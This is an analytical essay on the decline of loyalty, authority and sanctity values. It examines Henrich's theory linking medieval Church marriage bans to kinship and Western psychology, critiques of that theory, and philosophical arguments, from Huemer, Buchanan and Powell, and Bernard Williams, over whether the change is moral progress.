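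Ståhl's surveys measured two possible replacements, liberty and rationality. The rationality scale included questions such as whether it is immoral to hold irrational beliefs. Unbelievers barely differed from believers on either scale, so they don't seem to have replaced the sacredness of God with the sacredness of reason. Neither scale measured whether people hold other things sacred, such as a nation or a forest.

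In the books, loyalty words rose as sanctity words fell, with a correlation of −.89 across the years. This is weak evidence of a transfer from sanctity to loyalty, because any two series that trend in opposite directions will correlate strongly. Loyalty words correlated with the calendar year at .97 and sanctity words at −.88, so their trends alone would produce a correlation of about .97 × −.88 = −.85. After 1980 sanctity words also rose, whereas a transfer to loyalty should have kept them falling.

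Nationalism has the best historical evidence as a replacement for religion, but it has often revived religion instead. In Russia, Serbia, Georgia and other eastern post-communist countries, Stolz and colleagues found that younger people were about as religious as older ones, and sometimes more so. They think communist governments artificially suppressed religion and that it returned along with national feeling after 1990. They proposed this explanation after seeing that these countries did not fit their model. Jackson and Medvedev similarly suggest that Islam may have become part of national identity in Arab countries after colonial rule, which could explain why wealth has not made these countries less religious.

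The evidence for the other objects is only suggestive. Support for loyalty and authority can depend on whose side benefits, so some of it could plausibly shift to a political party. Some people already refuse to trade forests for any benefit. Treating the body as a temple is only weakly correlated with valuing chastity. This could mean that some people have moved their sense of sanctity from sex to health, or that the two were always separate concerns.

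These cases show that people can come to hold new things sacred, as Iranians did with their country's nuclear program. A transfer would also require that people who lose their religion do this more than people who keep it, which these cases do not show.

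## Kinship, the medieval Church and the psychology of WEIRD societies

Marta's family lost its religious habits over three generations. Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology at Harvard, thinks that binding values started to weaken in western Europe more than a thousand years earlier, when the Church began restricting whom people could marry. If he is right, Europeans came to care less about loyalty and obedience because their families had changed, and philosophers who later argued that the same moral rules apply to everyone were defending values that many people already held.

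Henrich was the lead author of the 2010 paper that drew psychologists' attention to WEIRD societies. Harvard Magazine's *Can the Catholic Church Help Explain Western Psychology?* notes that the paper did not try to explain the differences it described. He has since developed an explanation centered on kinship tightness, the extent to which a society relies on extended families, clans and cousin marriage.

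### How marriage rules could change morals

Farmers needed many people to defend their land and bring in the harvest, and large families joined by cousin marriage could supply them. Children in these families learned to obey their elders and take their relatives' side.

One survey question illustrates how this could affect moral judgment. You are in the car when your friend, driving recklessly, kills a pedestrian, and you must say whether you would lie in court to help him. Telling the truth is a betrayal if he is also your cousin and his parents will feed your children when your crops fail. But if you make your living by trading with strangers, you have more reason to want witnesses who tell the truth about anyone.

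*WEIRD People and The Western Church* (Passmore and Watts) summarizes the Church decrees that Henrich cites in *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020). In 305 a synod in Spain banned widowers from marrying their dead wives' sisters. Around 600 Pope Gregory I banned marriage between first cousins, and in 874 another ban covered third cousins. *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019) reports that the ban later reached sixth cousins and included in-laws. The Church also promoted marriage by choice, often told couples to set up their own households, and ended polygamy and legal adoption, so many family lines died out without a legitimate heir.

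By 1500 much of Europe lived in small households with few ties to distant relatives. People had to look beyond the family for spouses, partners and help. Henrich argues that they came to trust strangers more, think of themselves as individuals, and prefer rules that apply regardless of kinship. In his account, impersonal markets, Protestantism and laws based on individual rights grew out of this psychology.

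### Centuries under the Church and psychology today

Schulz, Henrich and their colleagues measured how long each country's population had lived under the medieval Western Church, allowing for migration after 1500. They measured kinship tightness with an index based on anthropologists' records of 1,291 societies, mostly from around 1900. The index combines cousin marriage, polygamy, extended households, descent through one parent's line, and communities built around clans. They also collected twentieth-century rates of cousin marriage.

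They compared these figures with 24 psychological outcomes. None measures sanctity, but several measure something close to authority or loyalty. The table gives correlations across countries.

| Outcome | Countries | Centuries under the Western Church | Kinship index | Cousin marriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants children to learn obedience | 109 | −.41 | .24 | .46 |
| Considers tradition important | 78 | −.32 | .23 | .52 |
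| Considers proper behavior important | 78 | .01 | .04 | −.06 |
| Executives hire relatives | 117 | −.43 | .25 | .51 |
| Would lie in court for a friend | 43 | −.69 | .26 | .63 |
| Trusts outsiders relative to family, friends and neighbors | 77 | .57 | −.40 | −.51 |

Most of these correlations fit the theory, but the result for obedience is fragile. When Schulz and colleagues controlled for four geographic factors, such as latitude and how well the land suits farming, obedience was no longer related to time under the Church, though it was still related to the kinship index. The result for tradition was more robust. An extra 500 years under the Church was associated with a tradition score about 0.8 standard deviations lower.

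Kinship may also explain less than half of the link between the Church and psychology. An extra century under the Church went with a kinship score about 0.24 standard deviations lower. A kinship score one standard deviation lower went with a score 0.21 higher on a scale that combines 17 of the outcomes. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through kinship:

0.24 × 0.21 ≈ 0.05

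The total was 0.13 per century, so kinship accounts for about two-fifths of it. This estimate is rough because the figures come from separate models and errors in the old records would make kinship look less important than it is. In their own tests of this step, Schulz and colleagues found that kinship accounted for a substantial part of the link among the children of immigrants, but their estimates across countries were too imprecise to settle the question.

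Countries differ in many other ways, including wealth and government, so the researchers also compared 440 regions within European countries. People in regions with an extra thousand years under the Church scored about 0.15 standard deviations lower on conformity and obedience. That is less than half the gap in binding values between American humanities graduates and people who never went to college, though the scales differ. The regional results mostly held after the researchers controlled for education, income, Roman roads, and medieval universities and monasteries.

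Finally, they studied people born in Europe to immigrant mothers. Among those who grew up in the same country, an extra thousand years under the Church in the mother's homeland was associated with differences of 0.16 to 0.29 standard deviations in individualism, conformity, trust and expectations of fair treatment. These people shared the same national laws and schools, so something they inherited from their families probably matters. That could be kinship norms, but parents also pass on religion, political views and memories of corrupt officials.

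### Kinship tightness and moral values

Enke (2019), in *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, tested the connection with moral values more directly, and without relying on the Church. His index of kinship tightness is the share of four features that a society traditionally had:

kinship tightness = (extended families + living with parents after marriage + descent through one line + local clans) ÷ 4

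Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Cousin marriage isn't included. Fourteen ethnic groups within China's present borders average 0.8.

Enke's theory is about how concern for others falls with distance. Let *d* be how distant someone is from you, from 0 to 1, *γ* your general level of altruism, and *θ* the strength of your universal values, also from 0 to 1. You give relatives' welfare a weight of *γ*. For anyone outside the family, the weight is:

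*γ* × [1 − *d*(1 − *θ*)]

If *γ* is 0.5 and a stranger's distance is 0.8, you give the stranger's welfare a weight of 0.1 when *θ* is 0. When *θ* is 1, the stranger gets a weight of 0.5, the same as your brother. In this model, people can therefore become more universal without caring less about their families.

The theory also covers sanctity. Where kinship is tight, parents expect no help from outsiders if a child catches a disease, and nearby relatives may be ill too. Parents therefore teach children to feel disgust at possible sources of infection. Members of tight families can also watch each other closely, so they can rely on shame in front of others and on revenge, while people who deal with strangers need guilt because it works when nobody is watching.

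Enke tested these predictions with historical records, modern surveys and internet searches. The last column gives the estimated difference between a society with none of the four features and one with all of them.

| Outcome | Who was compared | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to the local community | 83 historical societies | 1.14 to 1.16 |
| Length of the taboo on sex after childbirth | 371 historical societies | 0.46 to 0.83 |
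| Loyalty and authority relative to care and fairness | About 28,000 migrants | 0.29 to 0.37 |
| Moral importance of disgust | About 28,000 migrants | 0.36 to 0.39 |
| Moral importance of purity and decency | About 28,000 migrants | 0.41 |
| Shame relative to guilt, as reported | About 2,600 students in 36 countries | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| Shame relative to guilt, in Google searches | 72 combinations of country and language | 0.79 to 0.88 |

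Each range covers models with different controls. The lowest figure for students' shame and guilt, which comes from the model with the most controls, is not statistically significant. The Google result is also hard to interpret, since people may search for "shame" because they feel it or are writing an essay about it.

The best evidence about binding values comes from the migrants, who took the Moral Foundations Questionnaire on the YourMorals website. Enke compared migrants who lived in the same country but came from different ones. Controlling for education barely changed the results, so differences in schooling don't seem to explain them. The sanctity questions asked about disgust, purity and decency and did not mention God, so it is less likely that they simply measured religion.

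But the migrants chose to visit the website, and people who emigrate may differ from those who stay. The score for loyalty and authority is also a difference between two averages, so it could rise because binding values are stronger or because care and fairness are weaker. Answers to two individual questions suggest that both happen. Migrants from societies with tight kinship gave more weight to loyalty (0.11) and less to people's rights (−0.23), though the rights result was only borderline significant.

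Enke also found a possible link between loose kinship and religious decline. In the historical records, societies with loose kinship were more likely to worship a god who cares about human morality, but their descendants today are less likely to believe in hell. He suggests that these societies first needed religion to teach people to treat strangers well, and no longer needed it once people held those values. Enke calls the evidence tentative because so few of today's religions developed independently.

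### Countries that share a history

England, Australia and the United States have similar family structures partly because they share ancestors. If a researcher counts them as three independent cases, a single historical coincidence can look like a general pattern.

Passmore and Watts tested how much shared ancestry matters by reanalyzing 148 countries, using a family tree of languages to account for it. Without this adjustment, each extra century under the Western Church was associated with kinship scores 0.23 standard deviations lower, which matches the original result. With the adjustment, the figure fell to 0.06 (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.10). Over 500 years, this reduces the estimated drop in kinship scores from more than one standard deviation to 0.3.

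Schulz and colleagues had tried to address the same problem by comparing countries within continents and by widening their margins of error for countries that are close together or share a history. Wider margins make an estimate less certain but don't change its size, so widening them could not have revealed a drop like this one.

The smaller figure may be too low, though. Speakers of related western European languages mostly lived under the same Church, so removing what they have in common may also remove some of the Church's real effect. Passmore and Watts describe their language tree as coarse and call for further models. Their reanalysis also covers only whether the Church affected kinship, not whether kinship affects values, which matters more for Enke's argument.

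### What European families were like before the bans

The theory holds only if European families were close-knit before the Church intervened. Schulz says in the Harvard Gazette's *Roman Catholic Church ban in the Middle Ages loosened family ties* (2019) that there is good evidence they were much like families elsewhere.

Passmore and Watts are less confident. Written records from the Roman Empire mostly describe rich and powerful men. Reconstructions from languages and genes suggest that monogamy was already common in the Stone Age, thousands of years before the Church insisted on it. Roman aristocrats also seem to have rarely married the children of their father's brother or mother's sister, but such marriages are uncommon in most of the world, so this is weak evidence about Rome in particular. Enke himself notes that the extended family played a relatively small role in ancient Rome.

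If kinship ties were already loosening, the Church may have written down a change that was under way. This is hard to rule out because of how Schulz and colleagues counted years under the Church. According to Passmore and Watts, a country's years counted only if its ruler had put the Church's marriage policies into practice. A king whose nobles already married outside their clans would have found those policies easier to adopt, so loose kinship could have led to more years under the Church rather than the reverse. In Enke's theory, loose kinship also encourages moralizing religion, and he notes that most western European peoples converted to Christianity readily.

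The Eastern Church offers a partial check because it was also Christian but never adopted such broad bans on cousin marriage and was slow to enforce the rules it had. Schulz and colleagues found that time under the Eastern Church was mostly unrelated to the psychological outcomes once they controlled for geography, which suggests that Christianity alone doesn't explain the pattern. But Passmore and Watts's first model, without the language tree, linked a century under the Eastern Church to a fall of 0.19 in kinship scores, almost as large as the fall under the Western Church. If the Western Church's stricter bans loosened family ties, the difference between the two churches should be larger.

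Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no decisive natural experiment from history. Their best evidence for the later step in their argument, that kinship shapes psychology, comes from people whose mothers grew up in countries that had spent less than 120 years under the Church's marriage policies. This excludes almost every country where more than a tenth of the population has European ancestors. People from looser kinship backgrounds were still more individualistic and less conforming, by similar amounts. So kinship could matter even if Henrich is wrong about the Church.

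### Other explanations for European individualism

Enke traces kinship tightness partly to disease. Where malaria is common, travel is dangerous, and people have reason to work and trade close to home. Malaria risk and dependence on hunting and gathering together account for almost a quarter of the variation in kinship tightness across historical societies. Disease could also strengthen sanctity values independently of kinship. But controlling for malaria made little difference to the link between kinship tightness and moral values across countries.

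Markets may also have weakened kinship. People who can support themselves on wages need their relatives less and may have to leave them to find work. Passmore and Watts cite research suggesting that kinship often weakens this way today, including a study of women in rural Poland. Henrich replies that in Europe families changed first and impersonal markets followed. That claim depends on the same thin record of early medieval families.

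The anthropologist Agustín Fuentes raises a different objection in a commentary published with Henrich's *Cognitive bugs, alternative models, and new data* (2022). He argues that Henrich's book barely discusses slavery and colonialism, although both helped make Western countries rich. He also doubts that researchers can compare values such as trust and fairness across cultures using definitions taken from one of those cultures.

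Slavery is an awkward case for the claim that loose kinship leads people to apply moral rules to everyone. Henrich presents the American Declaration of Independence as a product of WEIRD thinking about individual rights, but Fuentes points out that these rights originally applied only to certain white men. Henrich replies in an endnote that the contradiction bothered the founders and that they knew the country would eventually have to resolve it. Even so, people who have small families and believe in universal principles can exclude most of humanity from those principles for a long time.

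### Where reasoning fits in

Even if family structure shaped these values, reasoning might have amplified the change in them. It might instead be another product of looser kinship, with no effect of its own on values, or people might have used it to justify values they already had.

Schulz and colleagues' measure of analytic thinking gives some support to the view that reasoning is a by-product. People chose, for example, whether a pictured rabbit goes with a dog, because both are animals, or with a carrot, because rabbits eat carrots. More people chose by category in countries with a longer history under the Western Church (r = .70), and fewer did in countries with more cousin marriage (r = −.49). But the data covered only 31 countries, mostly European, and the correlation with the kinship index was just −.10. The task is also very different from the Cognitive Reflection Test, because neither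 pairing is a mistake.

Kinship may affect what people count as a good reason. Curtin, Barrett and colleagues argue in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment across societies* that people in societies with weak kinship ties pay unusually close attention to what someone intended. An American who excuses an accident may think she is following an obvious principle of justice, but her great-grandparents' clan might have considered only who died and which family owed compensation.

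Loose kinship may have started the decline in binding values, and reasoning may then have amplified it. This view fits the finding that analytic thinkers hold weaker binding values mainly in WEIRD countries. It also fits Eriksson and Strimling's model, in which opinion drifts only if some people find arguments from loyalty or sanctity hard to accept. Loose kinship could have produced such people, and centuries of debate could then have shifted opinion towards their view.

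The view that philosophy merely rationalized existing values assumes that the values changed first, and there is little direct evidence for that order. The psychological data all come from modern people, who live after both the marriage bans and the Enlightenment, so nobody has measured what Europeans valued in 1500. Schulz and colleagues themselves note that religions with universal ethical codes had spread across Europe and Asia about two thousand years ago, before the bans. Looser family ties may have helped people live by those codes, but they did not produce them. Even if people did accept a principle before anyone defended it well, the defense could still be sound.

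Researchers could separate the three possibilities by finding places where kinship and reasoning changed at different times.

| Role of reasoning | Families loosen, schooling stays the same | Schooling improves, families stay tight |
|---|---|---|
| By-product of looser kinship | Binding values fall and people think more analytically | Binding values stay the same |
| Amplifier | Binding values fall a little | Binding values change little until families loosen too |
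| Rationalization | Binding values fall first and new arguments follow | People defend their old values more skillfully |

A government housing lottery could provide the first kind of change. Chance would decide which young couples moved away from their parents, and researchers could test their values and thinking for several years before and after. New secondary schools in villages where clans remain strong could provide the second. To distinguish rationalization from the other explanations, researchers would also have to give people good objections to their arguments for universal rules. People who only wanted a justification would probably keep the value and look for another argument.

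Medieval court records might help establish the original order of events. If witnesses in one diocese began to testify against their own relatives soon after its bishop enforced the marriage bans, and witnesses in a neighboring diocese began only after its bishop did the same a century later, changes in the family would be a more likely cause than philosophy. Historians would also need records from before the bans, and few places are likely to have kept them.

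## The case that weaker binding values are moral progress

*Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) explains that anyone who calls a change moral progress needs a moral standard and evidence that the change meets it. Historians might learn from medieval court records how Europeans came to care less about obeying their elders, but not whether they were right to. Philosophers and psychologists have made at least four arguments that could show that weaker loyalty, authority and sanctity values are progress.

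The growing acceptance of same-sex relationships is a good case for testing them, because many people already regard it as progress and it is closely tied to sanctity. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) describes two web studies of 24,739 people and 20 disputed issues, including same-sex marriage. Scores on the five moral foundations helped predict people's views even after the researchers controlled for ideology and religiosity, and sanctity was the best predictor of the five on most issues.

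*A psychological account of the unique decline in anti-gay attitudes* (Kumar, Kodipady and Young, 2023) reports that the share of American adults opposed to same-sex marriage fell from 57 percent in 2001 to 31 percent in 2019. Support roughly doubled among Republicans (23 to 44 percent) and white evangelical Protestants (13 to 29 percent), so the change was not confined to people who were already liberal or secular.

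### Debunking disgust and group loyalty

A debunking argument discredits a belief by explaining why people would hold it even if it were false. The philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene use such arguments selectively, rejecting some moral intuitions because of their origins and keeping others. Applied to binding values, the argument has four premises:

1. People feel disgust because it kept their ancestors away from disease, and loyalty because it held coalitions together.
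2. These causes would have produced the same feelings whether or not the acts in question were wrong.
3. A feeling that people would have either way is no evidence that an act is wrong.
4. Care and fairness have support that does not depend on causes like these.

If all four are true, reflective people who discount disgust and group loyalty are ignoring bad evidence.

The philosopher Michael Huemer makes the case against loyalty in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016). He argues that groups that taught their members to put the group first tended to survive and expand by outcompeting groups that did not. Surviving societies would therefore teach loyalty even if outsiders mattered just as much as members. He explains harsh views of adultery similarly, since a man who unknowingly raised another man's child had fewer resources for his own children.

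Some experiments suggest that disgust affects judgments of gay people for reasons unrelated to ethics. *Moral Foundations Theory* describes one in which people made to feel disgusted reported more negative attitudes towards gay men, but not towards lesbians. Someone who objects to same-sex relationships on principle should object to both. In another experiment, people judged various wrongs and then tried to think of circumstances that would change their minds. Their anger about harm and unfairness fell, but their disgust did not. Small experiments on disgust often fail to replicate, so these results are suggestive at best.

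The main difficulty is the fourth premise. Parents who cared about their children's suffering left more descendants, and people who dealt fairly kept their trading partners. Concern for strangers may also have a historical cause, if looser kinship encouraged it. Anyone who rejects loyalty because natural selection favored it would have to reject ordinary care and fairness too.

Singer answers that evolution cannot easily explain impartial concern for everyone, because helping distant strangers at one's own expense does not spread one's genes. Huemer similarly argues that belief in moral equality looks like a product of rational reflection because it opposes the biases that genes and culture would produce. But these arguments do not defend much of care and fairness as most people practice them. A mother who would save her own child before two strangers' children is acting on care, and evolution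 would predict her partiality.

Whether a value resists an evolutionary bias is also a poor test of whether it is true. A monk who vows lifelong celibacy and obedience defies his reproductive interests more thoroughly than most donors to charity do. If defying those interests made a value trustworthy, some of the strictest forms of sanctity and authority would be trustworthy too.

Even a successful debunking argument removes only one piece of evidence for a moral view. Someone who condemns gay relationships purely because they disgust him would have no reason left, but answering someone who relies on scripture would take a different argument. Likewise, a woman may owe her friend loyalty because of a promise or years of kindness, regardless of why their ancestors formed coalitions.

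### Convergence on liberal values

Huemer also argues that history provides positive evidence for liberal values. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. His argument is an inference to the best explanation:

1. Over centuries, societies around the world have become more liberal about slavery, torture, war, women's votes and many other issues.
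2. These changes fit together as parts of one outlook.
3. Genes change too slowly to explain the trend, and a separate cultural cause for each issue would make the fit between them a coincidence.
4. If liberalism is true and people can sometimes recognize moral truths, a trend like this is what one would expect.

Huemer notes that Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today, and that slavery is now illegal in every country. He compares these changes with what happened in science, where societies began with very different beliefs about the origin of the Earth and gradually came to agree.

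Huemer thinks moral progress happens gradually. In each generation, a few people who are slightly less biased than their neighbors notice an error in the prevailing morality. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, and later reformers could start where he left off. Huemer expects reformers to win because they tend to argue better and to have influential jobs, such as writing or teaching.

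The second reason weakens Huemer's case. If professors and writers spread their values because people listen to them, their mistakes will spread too. A trend towards the views of influential people is evidence of truth only if those people are usually right about morality, which is part of what he needs to show.

A trend supports a theory only if it would be less likely were the theory false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the trend if liberalism is true ÷ probability of the trend if it is false)

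Suppose someone starts with even odds that liberalism is true and thinks the trend would have a 60 percent chance of occurring if it were. If the trend would have only a 10 percent chance if liberalism were false, the odds rise to 6 to 1, and she should be about 86 percent confident in liberalism. If it would have a 50 percent chance otherwise, the odds rise only to 1.2 to 1, or about 55 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show that the trend is weaker evidence for liberalism if other causes were likely to produce it anyway.

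Some plausible causes would affect many issues at once, which answers Huemer's worry about coincidence. Looser kinship could make people more concerned with strangers in general. The wider appeal of harm and fairness arguments would also push opinion in a liberal direction on many issues, whether or not liberalism is true. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that people who reject objective moral truths can use such causes to explain the history better than Huemer can.

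The history is also less uniform than the first premise suggests. Huemer finds it hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved the other way, but opinion on immigrants' rights and on parents beating their children has done so in recent decades. Jackson and Medvedev also found that national values have diverged. Huemer allows that moral progress is slow and incomplete, and Jackson and Medvedev's forty years of data are a short period on his timescale. Still, countries can move in the same direction without converging, and on obedience some did not even move in the same direction.

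Acceptance of same-sex relationships fits Huemer's pattern better, since it has risen in many countries. But Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the American change to straight people learning that a friend or relative was gay. Huemer could reply that getting to know a gay relative is one way to discover a moral truth. That may be so, but such contact would make people more accepting even if there were no moral truth.

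Most of Huemer's examples concern violence and domination, so they provide little evidence about binding values as such. The Quakers who campaigned against slavery did so without giving up their religion. His argument counts against loyalty that leads people to conquer or enslave outsiders, and against authorities that rule by terror. But it gives no clear reason to stop fasting, honoring grandparents or feeling special concern for one's town.

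### Wider standing and unfounded prohibitions

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give a more specific account of progress in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), one that does not require every liberal trend to be an improvement. They hold that morality improves in several ways, two of which bear on binding values. People can recognize that the interests of those they used to exclude count in their own right, and they can stop condemning acts that were never wrong.

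Buchanan and Powell argue that humans evolved to be wary of outsiders when there are signs of danger, such as disease or hostile groups, but can be more inclusive when the danger recedes. Safety therefore makes moral progress possible but doesn't guarantee it. If they are right, weaker group loyalty could be an improvement in a safe society, even though a threatened society might have needed stronger loyalty.

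Some evidence suggests that threat strengthens binding values. *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition* (Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi and colleagues, 2020) cites nationally representative surveys in which people valued loyalty more, and fairness less, shortly after the London bombings of July 2005 than shortly before. It also cites an experiment in which news about a terrorist attack made obedience to authority more salient and people less willing to help outsiders. Both effects are short-term, so they don't establish that a century of safety would weaken binding values.

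Huemer rejects a similar explanation based on security because aristocrats were the safest and richest people in illiberal societies and did much of the oppressing. A defender of Buchanan and Powell could answer that aristocrats had rivals and rebellions to fear, or that safety does little to make people more liberal without institutions that bring them into peaceful contact. The first answer is convincing only if someone can measure how threatened people felt without inferring it from how illiberal they were.

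The two kinds of progress would change some expressions of each binding value and leave others alone.

| Value | What progress would change | What it could leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Treating outsiders' suffering as unimportant | Doing more for a friend than for a stranger |
| Authority | Demanding obedience because of someone's sex or caste | Obeying a fair court or a competent ship's captain |
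| Sanctity | Punishing people for acts that are not wrong | Keeping a shrine quiet or tending a grave |

People can extend moral standing more widely without becoming less loyal to their families, as in Enke's model. A lower score on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire doesn't by itself show whether a person has stopped despising foreigners or stopped visiting her father.

The hard part is deciding which prohibitions are unfounded. If a prohibition is well founded only when breaking it harms someone, nearly every purely sanctity-based rule fails, but only because that standard already excludes sanctity. A defender of sanctity could agree that people should drop unfounded prohibitions and still insist that incest or desecration is degrading even when it hurts no one. To persuade him, critics would have to argue for their standard instead of pointing out that his rules don't meet it.

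Same-sex relationships are an easier case because the prohibition had obvious victims. Kumar and colleagues describe how American families disowned openly gay people and employers fired them without legal consequences. Removing those penalties extended moral standing to more people. It would have been an improvement even if some people still believed, for religious reasons, that they themselves should not enter a same-sex relationship.

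How people changed their minds also complicates the idea that weaker binding values led to acceptance. Kumar and colleagues propose that a parent or friend first saw the harm done to someone they loved, then applied the same judgment to strangers to be consistent. For a father who refused to abandon his gay son, loyalty would have helped overturn a sanctity norm. They also propose that many people changed their minds because they came to believe that being gay is genetic and therefore not a choice. This is weaker reasoning, because whether a desire is inborn does not settle whether acting on it is right.

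Kumar and colleagues also note that the gay people who gained most were those whose lives came closest to traditional American ideas of family. Many people still do not accept gay people who have several partners or who do sex work. Much of the public seems to have kept its ideas about respectable relationships and extended them to include gay couples.

### Authoritarianism and prejudice

The remaining argument holds that binding scores measure something other than morality. In outline:

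1. People with high binding scores tend to be more authoritarian and more prejudiced.
2. They also tend to want certainty and safety, whereas people who value care and fairness tend to be more empathic.
3. Values with these motives and effects are not moral values in the sense that care and fairness are.

It would follow that people whose binding values weaken lose nothing of moral worth, and may become better.

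Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues cite research by Matthew Kugler, John Jost and Sharareh Noorbaloochi that linked binding values to two traits. One is right-wing authoritarianism, a tendency to submit to established authorities and support punishing people who defy convention. The other is social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others. They also cite research linking binding values to prejudice against outsiders and to blaming victims of rape.

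They then tested the link with motives in 225 students at New York University and 249 online workers. Participants completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and scales for need for closure (disliking uncertainty), enjoyment of effortful thinking, fear of death and empathy.

| Motive | Binding values, students | Binding values, online | Care and fairness, students | Care and fairness, online |
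|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for closure | .35 | .18 | .11 | .14 |
| Enjoyment of thinking | −.32 | −.19 | .09 | .21 |
| Fear of death | .28 | .16 | .02 | −.07 |
| Empathy | .07 | −.10 | .38 | .42 |

The difference in empathy is clear in both samples. The difference in need for closure is not clear, because among the online workers need for closure was almost as closely related to care and fairness as to binding values. Together, the motives explained 21 percent of the variation in binding scores among students and 8 percent among the online workers, so most of the variation came from something else. The title calls moral foundations a "product" of such motives, which goes well beyond the data. Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues say they did not test a causal model.

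Some of the link with authoritarianism is close to true by definition. A person who agrees that all children need to learn respect for authority will score higher on the authority foundation, and scales of authoritarianism include similar items. The link with group dominance is less direct. In *Mapping the Connections between Politics and Morality*, Federico, Weber and colleagues (2013) found that binding values aligned with authoritarianism and belief in a dangerous world, whereas social dominance aligned mainly with lower care and fairness scores. Weakening people's respect for authority may therefore not reduce their desire for their own group to dominate others.

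High binding scores also often come with high scores for care and fairness. *Moral Foundations Theory* describes an analysis that sorted some 21,000 Americans into four groups. The social conservatives (2,688 people) had high binding scores, low care and fairness scores, and high authoritarianism. But a larger group, which the researchers called the religious left (6,397 people), scored fairly high on all five foundations. About 70 percent of the people in these two groups thus scored fairly high on care and fairness as well as on the binding foundations. Because the participants were volunteers, these numbers don't measure how common each type is in the country, but they do show that the combination is not rare.

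Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When Morality Opposes Justice*, had already challenged the idea behind the third premise. They argue that nearly all moral psychologists took morality to be about protecting individuals and therefore treated practices that protect nobody as mere conventions or even moral affronts. On that definition, chastity could never be a moral value for its own sake, whatever the data showed. Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues reply that Haidt and Graham merely assert that binding values are moral.

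The two sides partly use "moral" in different senses. In the descriptive sense, a value is moral if people treat it as a matter of right and wrong, and Haidt and Graham have good evidence that many people treat loyalty, authority and sanctity that way. In the evaluative sense, a value is moral only if people ought to hold it. We cannot determine whether people ought to hold a value by surveying the fears of those who do, because a frightened person can support a good rule. Empathy does not guarantee good values either, since it can lead a manager to promote a friend over a better candidate.

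The evidence about prejudice matters more, because prejudice harms people whatever its source. Medical Xpress' *Certain moral values may lead to more prejudice, discrimination* (2018) describes research by Andrew Monroe in which people who put purity rules above caring for others were more likely to see gay and transgender people as less human. They were also more prejudiced and more supportive of discriminatory policies. This is a good reason to welcome weaker sanctity values where they have that effect. But these people ranked purity above care, so strengthening care might help as much as weakening sanctity.

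Defenders of binding values can also point out that liberals are prejudiced too. Crawford (2017) compared attitudes towards many groups and found a broadly symmetrical pattern, with people on either side of social issues hostile to groups they disagreed with. Prejudice is therefore a weak reason to say that conservatives' values are not moral. But this doesn't make the two kinds of prejudice equally harmful. A gay man who loses his job or his family because of someone's disgust is worse off than an evangelical whose colleagues are dismissive of him.

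Critics of sanctity could therefore drop the claim that it isn't a moral value and object to the harm instead. They would have a strong case against the rules that make gay people lose their jobs and families, but they would have to show harm separately for every other rule. They would find little to object to in a congregation that fasts during Lent and thinks no worse of neighbors who don't.

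## The case that something of value is lost

Suppose a congregation that fasts during Lent gradually gives up the fast. Its members treat their neighbors as well as before, so someone who cares only about harm has no reason to mind. Some philosophers and social scientists think the members may have lost something anyway. They may no longer know something they used to know. The fast may have held them together, or done them good in ways no one noticed. Or it may have been worth keeping simply because it was good and already existed.

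### Bernard Williams on how reflection can destroy knowledge

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge. His argument concerns thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* contrasts "courageous" with "good." Calling Jane good praises her without describing her much, while calling her courageous also describes her as willing to face risk.

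Sacrilege, honor and chastity are thick concepts too. Moore (2003) explains in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* that such concepts guide action, because applying one usually means giving a reason to do or avoid something. But whether they apply depends on the facts. For example, a man accused of infidelity can clear himself by showing that he broke no agreement.

Williams imagined a society whose members use these concepts confidently but hardly ever ask general questions about them. In a village like that, reflection could destroy knowledge as follows:

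1. Villagers learn as children what counts as sacrilege, and they correct each other's mistakes. If a man ate meat on a fast day because the priest had excused him, they withdraw the charge.
2. Many of their judgments are therefore true, and they make them because of the facts that make them true. Williams counts this as knowledge.
3. Some villagers study history or meet people who never fast, and they discover that some of the beliefs behind the concept are false.
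4. They no longer want to think in terms of sacrilege. They can't keep using the concept as a neutral label, because using it means treating the act as something to avoid.
5. They can no longer make the judgments, so they no longer have the knowledge.

According to Moore, Williams thought this had happened to chastity, which modern societies have given up or drifted away from over the past two centuries. Oscar Wilde had a similar attitude to blasphemy, another sanctity concept. He was willing to call a short story disgusting and horrible, but not blasphemous, because, he said, that was not a word of his.

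Williams denied that thick concepts could be neatly separated into description and judgment, so he didn't think the villagers could keep the knowledge and drop only the disapproval by saying "he ate meat on a fast day" instead of "he committed sacrilege." He accepted an argument by the philosopher John McDowell, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains using the word "chaste." Someone who didn't understand the sexual morality behind the word couldn't predict how people would apply it to new cases, such as a widow who dances at her sister's wedding. To do so, an anthropologist would at least have to imagine caring about chastity.

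### Whether it was knowledge in the first place

The obvious objection is that the villagers never had this knowledge. If sacrilege means offending a god and there is no god, every accusation of sacrilege was false. Villagers in the 1600s could agree on the signs of a witch and apply them consistently, but they did not know that anyone was a witch. The Observer (2011), a student newspaper, notes that Williams himself thought a traditional society's concepts were very likely to have false implications.

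Moore replies that reflection can show that people were wrong about what a concept does without making every judgment that used it false. People once wrongly believed that physical space followed Euclid's geometry, but they still knew that the angles of a Euclidean triangle add up to two right angles. This defense works better for some concepts than for others. "Witch" has a false belief built into its meaning, and "sacrilege" may too. "Chaste" probably doesn't, since a person can be chaste whether or not any god approves.

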